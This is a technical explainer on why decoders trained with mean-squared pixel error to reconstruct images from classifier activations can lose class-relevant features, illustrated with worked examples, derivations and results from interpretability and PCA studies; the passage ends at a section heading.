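# Why reconstruction losses can drop classification-relevant features when network activations are decoded into images

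## What is a decoder of network activations, and what is it trained to do?

An image classifier is a function f that takes an image x and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute f in a sequence of steps called layers. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes the usual design for images. Each layer passes a set of learned filters over the previous layer's output and sets negative results to zero. Some layers then keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood (max pooling). Finally, the softmax function turns the last layer's numbers into probabilities that sum to one. Training adjusts the filters to lower the cross-entropy, −log p(y | f(x)), where y is the image's true class. This loss is small when the network gives the true class a high probability.

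A layer's activation, written h, or $h_l$ for layer l, is the set of numbers the layer outputs for a given image. In AlexNet, a 2012 network that classifies photographs into 1,000 ImageNet classes, the activation of the last layer before the softmax is a list with one number per class. Activations from the early layers are grids that follow the layout of the image. A person can learn very little by reading any of these numbers directly.

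A decoder turns them back into something a person can look at. It is a second network g that takes an activation h and outputs an image g(h), the decoded image. To train it, researchers run many images through the classifier, feed the resulting activations to g, and adjust g until its outputs resemble the originals. They need a measure of resemblance, and the common choice is a pixel loss, the mean squared error (MSE):

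$$\mathrm{MSE}(x, g(h)) = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\bigl(x_i - g(h)_i\bigr)^2$$

Here D is the number of pixel values, which for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is 3,072.

The formula looks like a bare convenience, but it also follows from a probability model. Suppose that the original image equals the decoded image plus random noise, drawn independently for each pixel value from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with variance σ². The negative log-likelihood of the original is then

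$$-\log p(x \mid h) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\bigl(x_i - g(h)_i\bigr)^2 + \frac{D}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2).$$

If σ² is a fixed constant, the second term does not depend on g, and the first is the MSE times D/2σ². The decoder that makes the originals most probable is therefore the one with the lowest MSE. *Simple and Effective VAE Training with Calibrated Decoders* (2020) states this equivalence for variational autoencoders, which learn an encoder and a decoder together. *Beta-Sigma VAE* (2024) notes that the log-variance term matters only when the variance can change. A constant σ² only sets how heavily the pixel error weighs against any other term in the loss.

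The probability model also assumes that every pixel value has the same noise variance, so an error on the strap of a sandal adds exactly as much to the loss as an equal error on the empty background. The classifier f supplies h and does not otherwise appear in the formula.

### Three ways from an activation to an image

Zeiler and Fergus built an influential early tool, the deconvnet, which ran the classifier's own operations in reverse instead of using a trained decoder. Max pooling discards the position of the largest value in each neighbourhood, so they recorded those positions while the original image passed through the network and used them when reversing the pooling. The resulting pictures are crisp, but they are a doubtful guide to what h contains, because the recorded positions hold information about the original image that h lacks.

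Later methods start from h alone, and then they meet a difficulty: many different images can produce the same activation. Wu, Goodman and Ermon (2021), in *Improving Compositionality of Neural Networks by Decoding Representations to Inputs*, describe the ideal answer as a set. Write $f_l(x)$ for the activation that image x produces at layer l. The set is then

$$S(h) = \{\hat{x} : \hat{x} \text{ comes from the image distribution and } f_l(\hat{x}) = h\}.$$

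Any image in S(h) is a legitimate decoding of h. The network also assigns it the same class as the original, because the layers after l receive identical activations and no other input. If we could sample from S(h), decoding would not lose the features that matter for classification. Wu and colleagues concede that in practice nobody knows how to construct this set, and the three methods below are different substitutes for it.

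**Searching for a matching image.** Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, go after the condition $f_l(\hat{x}) = h$ directly. They start from random noise and change the pixels step by step, by gradient descent, to minimise

$$C\,\frac{\lVert f_l(\hat{x}) - h\rVert^2}{\lVert h\rVert^2} + R(\hat{x}).$$

The first term is the distance between the two activations, and C is a weight. The objective does not use the original pixels. The second term, R, is a hand-made description of natural images. It keeps pixel intensities within a normal range and penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Randomly shifting the image by small amounts during the search also gives crisper results. Without R, the search tends to end in high-frequency noise that a person cannot interpret, because the classifier has discarded so much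 low-level detail that the activation barely constrains that detail.

The method is slow. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2015) reports about 6 seconds per image on a graphics processor, against roughly 5 milliseconds for a trained decoder. The results also depend on the prior and the network. *Readout Representation* (2025) applies this kind of search to recent encoders, replacing the hand-made R with an untrained image-generating network. On CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, the search is unstable and often ends in a single uniform colour.

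**Training a decoder on a finished classifier.** Because the original image x is itself a member of S(h), Dosovitskiy and Brox instead train g to return x. They keep AlexNet's weights fixed and train a separate decoder for each layer on the ImageNet training images, with squared pixel error as the loss. The decoder for the last layer turns 1,000 numbers into an image of 128 by 128 pixels, using three fully connected layers and five layers that enlarge the picture. This method needs no hand-written prior, because g learns the regularities of natural images from the training data. An ideal decoder of this type outputs the expected pre-image, which is the average of all images that could have produced h. Mahendran and Vedaldi consider this a weakness if the aim is to study how ambiguous h is.

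The two methods produce different images because their losses differ. From AlexNet's upper layers, the decoder gives blurred images with the right colours and objects in roughly the right place, while the search gives sharper images in which colour and position are wrong. In another network, Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions of a monkey and a spoonbill from a late layer contain several copies of the animal's parts, at various positions and sizes. A person would call these bad reconstructions, yet their activations are close to those of the originals. The trained decoder can fail in the opposite way, producing an image that is close to the original in pixels but whose activation is some way off, and its training would not penalize that difference.

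Researchers still train decoders for networks that have already been trained. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) train a separate decoder for each of several frozen image encoders of the kind used in current vision-language models. They train each decoder with squared error on 115,000 photographs.

**Training the decoder and the classifier together.** Wu and colleagues call their version a Decodable Neural Network, or DecNN. One decoder serves all L layers, and the two networks share a single objective, written here as a loss to minimise:

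$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(y \mid f(x)) \;-\; \frac{\beta}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log p(x \mid g(h_l))$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy. The second is the reconstruction error averaged over the layers, which by the identity above is squared pixel error up to constants. The weight β is 10 in all the paper's experiments. In the main experiments, the classifier has eight layers of 128 numbers each, and the decoder g, built on the ResNet-18 design, expands the activation of any layer into an image of 32 by 32 pixels. For a colour image, even the first layer's activation has only 1/24 as many numbers as the image g must rebuild from it.

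Dosovitskiy and Brox decode a classifier that was not trained to keep images recoverable. In a DecNN, which is trained jointly, the reconstruction error also adjusts the classifier's weights and pushes it towards activations that g can invert. The decoded pictures therefore come from a classifier trained to be decodable, not from an existing one that a reader may want to understand. Joint training does little harm to accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, DecNN reached 88.8 per cent against 87.7 for a standard network of the same kind, and on the celebrity photographs of CelebA both reached 90.8. But training is slower. One pass through the Fashion-MNIST training data took 99 seconds, against under 14 for the standard network.

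### What people do with decoded images

The oldest use of a decoder is to see what information a layer keeps. Anything that appears correctly in g(h) could be recovered from h, at least by a decoder that has also learned what images are usually like. Dosovitskiy and Brox found, surprisingly, that colour and rough layout survive even in AlexNet's predicted class probabilities, where a classifier has no evident need of them. Allakhverdov and colleagues use the same logic to rank encoders. They get better reconstructions from SigLIP2 than from SigLIP at all four image sizes they tried. SigLIP is trained only to match images with text, while SigLIP2's training adds captioning, self-distillation and the prediction of masked content. The researchers train on pixel error but score the reconstructions by comparing an encoder's outputs for the original and decoded images.

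A second use of decoders is to explain a single decision. In *Explaining Neural Networks by Decoding Layer Activations*, Schneider and Vlachos (2020) train a decoder on a frozen classifier and show its output to a user beside the original image. They reason that a classifier encodes the properties its decision depends on and drops the rest, so a good decoder should restore those properties more faithfully than others. In decoded handbags, for instance, exact shades of grey disappear and a generic bag shape remains, so they infer that the classifier does not rely on exact greys. A later version of the work, *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (Schneider and Vlachos, 2022), reports a user study in which people without expertise could pick out concepts that were relevant or irrelevant to the classifier.

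Wu and colleagues built the DecNN for a third use, composing networks. In ordinary software, the output of one function can become the input of the next. Two image classifiers cannot be composed this way, because both take images and neither returns one. A decoded activation has the same shape as an input, so one can decode an activation h from one network and compute $f_2(g(h))$ with a second. They use this scheme to bring a network's predictions closer to those of a pretrained one, and to reduce a beard detector's reliance on information about baldness. In a recursive version, they feed decoded images back into the network whose activations were decoded.

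These uses place different requirements on g. A decoded image can be useful for checking whether colour survives to the last layer even if the classifier would label it differently from the original. An image meant to explain a decision needs to keep the original label, because an image that the network would put in another class can hardly show why the network assigned the original class. In composition, the second network receives only the decoded image, so any class information missing from it is lost to every later step.

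### Pictures that turn into the wrong class

The appendix to Wu and colleagues' paper shows rows of randomly picked decoded images from Fashion-MNIST and CelebA. Each row shows the original followed by eight decodings, one per layer. Where the classifier was right, the decodings from later layers look increasingly like a typical member of the class. By the seventh or eighth layer, logos, patterns and shoe straps have disappeared, and a tank top, a rare kind of T-shirt in this data set, has become an ordinary T-shirt.

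In one row for a misclassified item, the two pieces of clothing that make up a dress merge, layer by layer, into a shirt. In CelebA the network predicts 18 yes-or-no attributes for each face, including whether the person wears a hat. Wu and colleagues show a man in a hat whom the network labelled as hatless, and the hat fades away along the row. In another row a hat takes on the colour of the background. Schneider and Vlachos had found similar changes with their frozen classifier. A misclassified sandal loses the dark gaps between its straps and starts to look like a sneaker, while a correctly classified sandal keeps them at the same layer. A misclassified bag gains the stumps of two sleeves. They consider such sequences helpful for understanding how the network changed the input's features, and at which layer.

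Late activations in a trained classifier depend strongly on the class it is about to predict. A decoder trained on pixel error learns what images usually accompany such activations, so it turns an activation typical of shirts into something like a shirt. When the classifier mistakes a dress for a shirt, the last decoded image may therefore only restate the wrong prediction in pixels, and reveal little about what in the dress caused it. A row of decoded images can look like a record of how the network reached its error, because the images follow the order of the computation and end on the wrong class, but this explanation fits the row just as well. Schneider and Vlachos warn of a related mistake, in which a user blames the classifier for a distortion that the decoder introduced.

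Even a careful viewer cannot tell from a decoded image whether the classifier would agree that it shows a shirt, because a classifier can respond to properties that a person does not notice. Wu and colleagues point out that their objective requires good reconstruction but does not require f to give the decoded image g(h) the same label as x. In the appendix they add that decoded images could look similar to the input and yet "map to completely different outputs", in which case they would poorly explain what f is doing. They also observe that the input and its reconstruction can differ a great deal, especially in later layers, and that a pretrained classifier may therefore respond to the two quite differently.

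They suggest that future work constrain decoded images to map to the same label as f(x). That label is the network's prediction, which may be wrong. For the man in the hat, this constraint would require the decoder to produce an image that the network again labels as hatless.

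## Why can a decoded image with low pixel error change the network's decision?

The error of a decoded image, e = g(h) − x, has one number for each of the D pixel values. The MSE measures how large the error is overall, but not where it is or whether it makes a pixel lighter or darker, and a classifier's decision can depend on both. Four mechanisms can give a decoded image a low pixel error and a different class. The examples below show each mechanism separately, although a real decoder may well have several at once. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and errors are given as total squared error, before division by D.

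### Small features cost little to leave out

In a 32 by 32 greyscale image (1,024 pixel values), the tail that turns an O into a Q might be a stroke of 12 pixels that each differ from their surroundings by 0.8. A decoder that deletes the stroke and reproduces everything else perfectly has a summed squared error of 12 × 0.8² = 7.68. A decoder that keeps the stroke but makes the whole image 0.1 too bright has an error of 1,024 × 0.1² = 10.24. The first decoder therefore has the lower error, even though it turns the Q into an O.

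Leaving out a feature of n pixels and contrast c adds nc² to the squared-error loss. Because contrast is squared, faint textures add even less than their area suggests. A pattern of contrast 0.2 spread over 100 pixels adds only 4, about half as much as the stroke. Rare features also add little, since training minimises the average loss over all images. If one image in a hundred has the stroke, never drawing it raises the average loss by less than 0.08. Another common pixel loss sums absolute differences instead of squares, but it penalises deleting the stroke even less relative to the brightness error. Deleting the stroke then adds 9.6, and the brightness error adds 102.4.

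The weighting by area and contrast determines how strongly each feature influences training and which features a decoder drops first when it cannot reproduce them all. The weighting does not by itself force a decoder to drop anything, because a decoder that gets both the stroke and the brightness right has zero error, which is lower than the error of the other two.

Some of the clearest cases come from robot control. Dreamer is a system that learns to control simulated robots from camera images, which it compresses with an autoencoder. Okada and Taniguchi (2020), in *Dreaming*, describe a failure they call object vanishing, in which small or thin objects that the task depends on do not appear in their correct positions in the reconstructed images. They attribute this to the pixel loss, because errors on a small object are insignificant beside errors on larger objects and uninformative textures,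 so the training signal for the small object is weak. They removed the decoder and trained the encoder to produce distinguishable codes for different images. Their version scored best on five difficult tasks in which Dreamer suffers from vanishing objects. But they also changed how the system predicts the next state and added random cropping, and they call both changes indispensable, so the scores do not isolate the effect of the pixel loss.

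*MuDreamer* (2024) describes a more drastic version of the problem in a later system, DreamerV3. When real-world videos replaced the plain background behind the robot, DreamerV3 reconstructed details of the videos and lost the robot's body. *Xp-GAN* (2021) uses this effect to locate small moving objects in video. An ordinary autoencoder trained on the frames learns to reproduce only the background, so subtracting its output from a frame reveals where the objects are.

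In these systems the pixel loss also trained the encoder, so the compressed code may have lacked the missing objects too. Training a decoder for a frozen classifier cannot change h, but the pixel loss still gives the decoder the same weak signal about small features, even where h encodes them precisely.

### The ideal decoder outputs an average

Suppose now that the decoder can compute any function of h and that the training data are unlimited. Many images may still share one activation. Write μ(h) = E[x | h] for their average, with each image weighted by its probability. For any decoder g we can split the error in two:

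$$x - g(h) = \bigl(x - \mu(h)\bigr) + \bigl(\mu(h) - g(h)\bigr).$$

Squaring both sides gives

$$\lVert x - g(h)\rVert^2 = \lVert x - \mu(h)\rVert^2 + \lVert \mu(h) - g(h)\rVert^2 + 2\,\bigl(x - \mu(h)\bigr)\cdot\bigl(\mu(h) - g(h)\bigr).$$

Next, average over all the images that share the activation h. The difference μ(h) − g(h) is the same for every one of them, and x − μ(h) averages to zero because μ(h) is their mean. The last term therefore vanishes. Averaging over all activations leaves

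$$\mathbb{E}\lVert x - g(h)\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x\mid h]\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert g(h) - \mathbb{E}[x\mid h]\rVert^2.$$

The first term on the right depends on the classifier and the distribution of images but not on g, so no decoder can reduce it. The second term is zero when g(h) = E[x | h], so the ideal decoder outputs this average, which Dosovitskiy and Brox named the expected pre-image. The result is much older than decoders of activations, and *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers* (2026) calls it well known. A larger decoder or more data can shrink only the second term, which brings the output closer to the average.

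The images in this average all belong to S(h), so they share a class, but their average may lie outside S(h). In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) make the same point about image restoration, where an average of valid images is not necessarily a valid image.

Decoding an activation to its expected pre-image can change the class. In this example, the class depends on whether a mark is present, and the mark covers m pixels at strength 1 on a black background. The activation h determines that the mark is there but not which side it is on, and left and right are equally likely. The expected pre-image therefore shows the mark at half strength on both sides. It is too dark by 0.5 on the m pixels where the mark is and too bright by 0.5 on the m pixels where it is not, so the squared error is 0.25m + 0.25m = 0.5m. A decoder that always draws the mark at full strength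 on the same side has no error half the time and an error of 2m the other half, or m on average.

Suppose the classifier detects a mark only if at least one of the two places reaches a strength of 0.7. It detects the mark in every original, and h determines the class, but it detects none in the expected pre-image. The sharp guess would always preserve the class, even with the mark on the wrong side, but it has twice the pixel error of the expected pre-image. Raising the strength from 0.5 to 0.7 on just one side would also preserve the class. By the identity above, that adds only 0.2² × m = 0.04m to the error, or 8 per cent, but an ideal decoder trained on MSE alone will not make this change.

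A blank image also has an error of m, the same as the sharp guess. With more possible places for the mark, the blank image has the lower error of the two. If there are ten equally likely places, the average image shows the mark at strength 0.1 in each and has an error of 0.9m. A sharp guess has an expected error of 1.8m, while a blank image still has an error of m. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2016) gives a similar example with black and white zebra stripes. If a reconstruction has the right stripes but shifts them by one stripe width, every pixel is wrong. A plain grey image has no stripes, but it is half as far from the original and so has a quarter of the squared error.

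The two positions are a simple case of a more general formula. *On MMSE and MAP Denoising Under Sparse Representation Modeling* (2010) considers noisy signals built from an unknown selection of a few elements from a known dictionary. The estimate with the lowest squared error is an average of the best estimates for every possible selection, weighted by the probability of each selection. This average can be very untypical. *Learning from small data sets* (2023) gives an example with one unknown number where the average lies far from the most probable value.

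The same averaging affects colour. In their earlier work, Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained decoders for HOG, a hand-designed summary of edge directions. They computed HOG from greyscale copies of the images, so it contained no colour information. The decoder still often coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly, because the content of a picture largely determines their colour. Where the content does not determine the colour, as with some of the people, the decoder left areas grey, which is roughly the average of many possible colours.

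#### Why a sharp image costs twice as much

The factor of two between the average and the sharp guess holds beyond this example. Suppose a decoder draws one image at random from all those that share h, each in proportion to its probability. Its distance from the average then has the same distribution as the original's, so the second term of the identity equals the first and the total is twice the minimum. Blau and Michaeli prove this for image restoration, where the method is called posterior sampling, and *Denoising* (2024) recommends it to avoid "regression to the mean". Applied to activations, sampling would give an image in S(h), which keeps its class by construction. A decoder with perfect label agreement can therefore have twice the pixel error of one whose images never keep the class, and ranking the two by MSE would favor the wrong decoder.

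One way to get sharper images is to train an ordinary decoder on MSE and sharpen its output afterwards. *Posterior-Mean Rectified Flow* (2024) analyses this procedure for restoration, which computes the average and then draws a sharp image from all those that would have led to the same average. The error is again exactly twice the minimum. Two different activations can also have the same expected pre-image, so the sharpened image may look realistic and still belong to the wrong class.

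#### When an average is harmless

In the two-position example, the class changes because the classifier applies its threshold to each position separately. A classifier that added up the brightness of both positions would get the same total, m, from the expected pre-image as from the original. More generally, if the activation were a linear function of the image, h = Ax, the average of all images with activation h would also have activation h, so the network would give it the same class. Real networks are not linear, because they set negative values to zero and keep only local maxima, so the average can have a different activation and a different class.

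Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019), in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*, study the conflict between pixel error and classification. They take a fixed classifier and ask for the lowest error rate it can reach on restored images, given limits on the average distortion and on how far the distribution of restored images may differ from that of real ones. They prove that this error rate never rises when either limit is loosened. They conclude that distortion, unnaturalness and classification errors cannot all be minimal at once, but the theorem does not establish this, because the error rate could stay constant as the limits loosen. For instance, if the activation determines the image completely, one decoder can achieve the best value of all three. *Task-Oriented Lossy Compression with Data, Perception, and Classification Constraints* (2024) gives a toy example in which the conflict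 appears when there is noise. The conflict also occurs in the two-position example, where the classifier misses the mark in every decoded image at a pixel error of 0.5m but can find it in all of them at 0.54m.

### A limited decoder keeps what varies most

Real decoders have limited weights and training time. An "image" made of two independent numbers, x₁ and x₂, isolates the effect of these limits. Both numbers have mean zero, and their variances are 100 and 1, respectively. The activation contains both exactly, h = (x₁, x₂), so only one image fits each activation and the decoder doesn't have to average over several. The class is the sign of x₂, and the two signs are equally common.

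Suppose the decoder can render only one direction, and fills in the other with its average of zero. Its two options compare as follows.

| What the decoder renders | Decoded image | Expected squared error | Label agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (x₁, 0) | 1 | 50% |
| x₂ | (0, x₂) | 100 | 100% |

A decoder trained on MSE can reproduce 99 per cent of the variance in the images while agreeing with the original labels no more often than a coin toss would.

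For linear decoders, this behaviour follows from a standard result about principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most. Projecting onto these directions minimises the reconstruction error among linear mappings of a given size (Fua, *Non Linear Dimensionality Reduction*, lecture slides). The remaining error is the sum of the variances of the directions left out. PCA uses only the images, so class labels cannot influence which directions it keeps. Whether the class depends on low-variance directions in natural photographs must be measured, and *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (2024) reports that autoencoders learn the features useful for recognition last.

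A short training run can have a similar effect to a small decoder. Let the decoder output (w₁x₁, w₂x₂), with both weights starting at zero. Its expected error is

$$100\,(1-w_1)^2 + (1-w_2)^2.$$

Gradient descent with a step size of 0.0025 closes half of the remaining gap in w₁ at every step, but only 0.5 per cent of the gap in w₂. After ten steps the decoder renders x₁ at 99.9 per cent of its strength and x₂ at about 5 per cent. The total error has fallen from 101 to 0.9, so someone watching the loss curve could reasonably decide that training is finished. Bringing x₂ to half strength would take 138 steps. Larger steps offer limited help, because the error in x₁ grows when the step size is more than four times as large.

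Adam, the optimiser that Dosovitskiy and Brox used, adapts the step size for each weight separately. In this example it would remove most of the imbalance. Each weight in a real decoder affects many directions of the image, so Adam probably helps less there.

A new classifier trained on decoded images could learn to recognise the half-strength marks, because the pair of faint marks still differs from a blank image. But no classifier could recover the class from the decoded image (x₁, 0), because nothing in it depends on x₂. A theorem by Liu and colleagues makes this distinction exact by showing that processing an image can destroy a great deal of information without raising the error rate of the best possible classifier, as long as the processing never turns two images with different most probable classes into the same output.

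Schneider and Vlachos compared images decoded from a classifier's activations with the output of a reference autoencoder, which has the same architecture but whose encoder and decoder are both trained on pixel loss alone. The autoencoder's images were closer to the originals, but new classifiers performed better when trained on the images decoded from the classifier's activations.

### Small errors and the distance to the boundary

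In the training example, the decoder with x₂ at 5 per cent strength still gets its sign right. The class survives, but only just: any other error that is slightly larger and has the opposite sign would change it. How much error a decision can absorb depends on its margin, which is easiest to define for a linear classifier. Such a classifier computes a score

$$s(x) = w\cdot x + b$$

and assigns one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The vector w is the gradient of the score, which means that each of its entries gives the change in the score per unit change in one pixel. For a decoded image x + e the score is

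$$s(x+e) = s(x) + w\cdot e.$$

The class changes if w·e has the opposite sign to s(x) and a larger absolute value. The margin, |s(x)|/‖w‖, is the distance from the image to the nearest point where the score is zero. No error shorter than the margin can change the class.

Suppose the stroke is on a black background, and the classifier adds up the 12 stroke pixels and subtracts 4.8. The original then has a score of 12 × 0.8 − 4.8 = 4.8. Since w has twelve entries of 1 and is zero elsewhere, its length is √12, and the margin is 4.8/√12, or about 1.39. The squared margin is 1.92, which equals the squared error from fading the stroke to half its contrast. The table compares four errors that a decoder might make.

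| Error in the decoded image | Squared error | New score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke faded from 0.8 to 0.3 | 3.00 | −1.2 | changed |
| Stroke deleted | 7.68 | −4.8 | changed |
| Whole image 0.1 too bright | 10.24 | 6.0 | kept |
| Random noise of typical size 0.1 per pixel | 10.24 | about 4.8 ± 0.35 | kept |

The smallest of these errors changes the class, while excess brightness raises the score and random noise hardly affects it. Their effects differ because the angle between e and w differs. The most damaging error of a given length r points directly against w and lowers the score by r‖w‖. An error of the same length in a random direction typically changes the score by only r‖w‖/√D, because its effects on different pixels mostly cancel out. This image has D = 1,024 values, so random noise must be √D = 32 times as long, with 1,024 times the squared error, to have the same typical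 effect as an error in the worst direction. For the 128 by 128 colour images that the AlexNet decoder produces, D and the ratio in squared error are both 49,152.

A classifier can therefore withstand random noise of a given MSE and still change its decision on a decoded image with a far lower MSE. Adversarial examples come from deliberately searching for worst-case errors. An ordinary decoder does no such search, but its errors are not random either, because it leaves out particular features for the reasons described above. Where the score relies on one of those features, the error tends to point against w. Deleting the stroke is the extreme case. The error then points in exactly the worst direction, because every wrong pixel lies where w is positive and is too dark by the same amount.

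In a deep network, the relevant score is the difference between the two highest class scores, z_a − z_b, before the softmax. The distance to the boundary between these two classes is approximately

$$\frac{z_a(x) - z_b(x)}{\lVert \nabla_x (z_a - z_b)\rVert}.$$

This treats the network as linear around x, which is reasonable for very small errors. But the expected pre-image of a late activation can be far from the original, and it is often blurred in a way that no training image was. The gradient at the sharp original may then poorly predict the network's response to the blurred image.

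### When a low pixel error does protect the class

Margins also provide a guarantee, if a weak one. Suppose that for every image in a data set, no error shorter than r changes the class. The class can then change only where the squared error is at least r². If this happens for a share q of the images, the average squared error must be at least qr². Hence

$$q \le \frac{D\cdot \mathrm{MSE}}{r^2}.$$

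With D = 1,024, an MSE of 0.01 and margins of at least 10, at most about 10 per cent of the decoded images can change class. With the stroke detector's margin of 1.39, the formula gives a bound of 5.3, which is uninformative because a share cannot exceed 1. The bound is useful only when margins are wide compared with the total error over all pixels.

Large, high-contrast features are safer for a similar reason. Deleting a shape that covers 300 pixels at a contrast of 0.8 adds 192 to the total squared error, nearly nineteen times as much as making the whole image 0.1 too bright. A decoder with a total squared error of 10.24 cannot have deleted the shape. Even if all of that error came from fading the shape evenly, about 77 per cent of its contrast would remain. These features also tend to account for much of the variance in the images, so a limited decoder learns them early.

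The averaging usually does less harm in shallow layers, because fewer images fit any one activation and their average stays close to the original. Dosovitskiy and Brox report that reconstructions from AlexNet's convolutional layers look very similar to the input but lose fine detail towards the higher layers. The error roughly doubles between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected one. Even reconstructions from the first layer are somewhat blurred, because AlexNet moves its first filters across the image in steps of four pixels and then pools the results, which loses much of the detail. When Dosovitskiy and Brox trained an encoder of this design together with a decoder, the error from the first layer was still quite high. They explain that slightly blurring the details gives a lower loss than guessing them.

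These conditions can hold for some classes in a data set and fail for others. Trousers and handbags differ over hundreds of pixels, but in the Fashion-MNIST example from Schneider and Vlachos, the change from a sandal towards a sneaker involved only a few dark gaps between the straps. A decoder with an average pixel error large enough to erase the distinction between sandals and sneakers could well preserve the one between trousers and handbags.

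## Do natural images hide class information where pixel error hardly notices?

In the example with two numbers, a decoder could reproduce 99 per cent of the variance and still lose the class, because the class depended on the number that varied less. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun examine whether photographs resemble that example. They wanted to know why autoencoders can reconstruct images well yet learn features that are poor for recognition. Their main experiment filters images by variance, without using an autoencoder, and measures how well a network can learn to classify what is left.

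### Sorting an image by variance

The directions that PCA finds are called principal components. The first, v₁, is the pattern of unit length along which the images vary most, and each later one has the greatest variance among the patterns at right angles to those before it. Every image is the average image x̄ plus a weighted sum of all D patterns, so one can keep a chosen set K of components and drop the others:

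$$x_K = \bar{x} + \sum_{k\in K}\bigl(v_k\cdot(x-\bar{x})\bigr)\,v_k.$$

The average squared error of $x_K$ is again the sum of the variances left out.

In photographs, variance falls steeply from the first principal component to the last. Bizeul, Sutter and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Components*, show that the components with the highest variance capture an image's colours, while those with the lowest bring out its edges. In CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, the components after the first 512 together hold only about 2 per cent of the variance, and the last 1,024 of the 3,072 hold 0.02 per cent (*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, 2024). A decoder that reproduced the first 512 components perfectly and dropped the other 2,560 would have an error of about 2 per cent of the total variance.

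### Classifying the filtered images

Balestriero and LeCun projected every training and test image onto the top or bottom components, then trained a ResNet9, a small convolutional network, on the filtered images. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel photographs, test accuracy was 45 per cent with the top components holding 90 per cent of the variance, and 55 per cent with the bottom components holding 20 per cent. The two sets overlap, so this means that removing the bottom 10 per cent of the variance reduced accuracy more than removing the top 80 per cent. The bottom components also did better on the other data sets, with and without data augmentation, except where the images had no background.

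The 45 per cent accuracy on the top components matters more for decoding, because the best linear autoencoder with a limited code would output images cut down to those components. A decoder could produce such images with an error of only 10 per cent of the variance, and a new classifier trained on them would recognise fewer than half. Part of this shortfall arises because TinyImageNet is hard for a small network even without filtering. But the same network scored ten points higher with the bottom components, so the top ones lacked at least that much usable information.

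Filtering by share of variance, however, may compare a handful of components with thousands. *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* (Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues, 2024) reports that five components account for 90 per cent of the variance in CIFAR-10, and the remaining 3,067 account for the other 10 per cent. The count depends on preprocessing, such as whether one subtracts the average image first. When Ramesh and colleagues instead split the components into separate bands of equal number and trained a network on each, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell along with the variance. The last band gave 20 per cent accuracy, twice the rate of guessing.

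These results are compatible. A single high-variance component usually carries more class information than a single low-variance one, but low-variance components can carry far more per unit of pixel error because dropping them adds so little error. A pixel loss weights components by variance, regardless of how many there are, so the comparison per unit of pixel error is the relevant one for a decoder trained on MSE.

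Ramesh and colleagues also split ImageNet photographs into bands of spatial frequency, from broad shapes to fine detail, and a network trained on any one band reached more than 60 per cent accuracy. One high-frequency band gave 65 per cent even though people cannot recognise anything in its images. Much of the class information is therefore repeated across bands, which complicates the claim in the title of Balestriero and LeCun's paper. The top components contain some class information, and a decoder that drops fine detail does not necessarily drop the class.

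### A measure of how far the two tasks agree

To explain their results, Balestriero and LeCun analyse a linear network that has to classify and reconstruct from the same code. Let X hold one image per column and Y the corresponding labels. An encoder V compresses each image to K numbers, from which W predicts the label and Z rebuilds the image:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert W^\top V^\top X - Y\rVert_F^2 + \lambda\,\lVert Z^\top V^\top X - X\rVert_F^2.$$

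The subscript F means the sum of the squares of all entries. The weight λ sets how much reconstruction matters. At λ = 0, the best solution is ordinary least-squares regression of the labels on the images. As λ grows without limit, the solution moves continuously from this regression to PCA, which ignores the labels.

If classification and reconstruction call for the same K directions, λ makes no difference to the solution. Balestriero and LeCun report that this never happens in practice, so they use a graded measure:

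$$\mathrm{alignment}(k) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top Y\,U_k\rVert_F^2}{\lVert Y^\top Y\,U\rVert_F^2}.$$

Here each column of U records how strongly each image in the data set expresses one principal component, and U_k contains the first k columns. When each label is a list with a 1 for the right class and 0 elsewhere, YᵀY has a 1 for every pair of images that share a class. The measure divides the amount of this grouping that the first k components capture linearly by the amount that all D components capture. It lies between 0 and 1 and reaches 1 when k = D. In the two-number example, it is close to 0 for k = 1 and equals 1 for k = 2.

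Balestriero and LeCun computed the measure for seven data sets. For images without a background, alignment was already high when k was 20 per cent of the number of pixel values. It was lower for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10, which has similar pictures but a tenth as many classes. On TinyImageNet it rose only in proportion to k, so full alignment required every component. They conclude that backgrounds, finer classes and higher resolution each reduce alignment. The CIFAR comparison is reasonable evidence about the effect of the number of classes. But TinyImageNet differs from CIFAR in resolution, number of classes and subject matter, so we cannot tell how much each contributes.

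Handwriting is a good test of the background explanation because a scanned line of text is little more than ink on a plain page. In *Handwritten Text Recognition Lives in the High-Pixel Variance Subspace*, Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza (2026) repeated the filtering experiment on six collections in five languages and got the opposite result. A recogniser read the text nearly as well from top components holding a modest share of the variance as it did from full images. It read almost nothing from the bottom components, however much variance they held. The strokes vary more than anything else across such images, so a pixel loss weights them heavily.

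Fashion-MNIST, which Wu and colleagues used for their decoders, as did Schneider and Vlachos, also has plain backgrounds. Decoders trained on it should therefore lose less class information than decoders trained on photographs, although they can still lose details such as the gaps between sandal straps.

### Which features an autoencoder learns first

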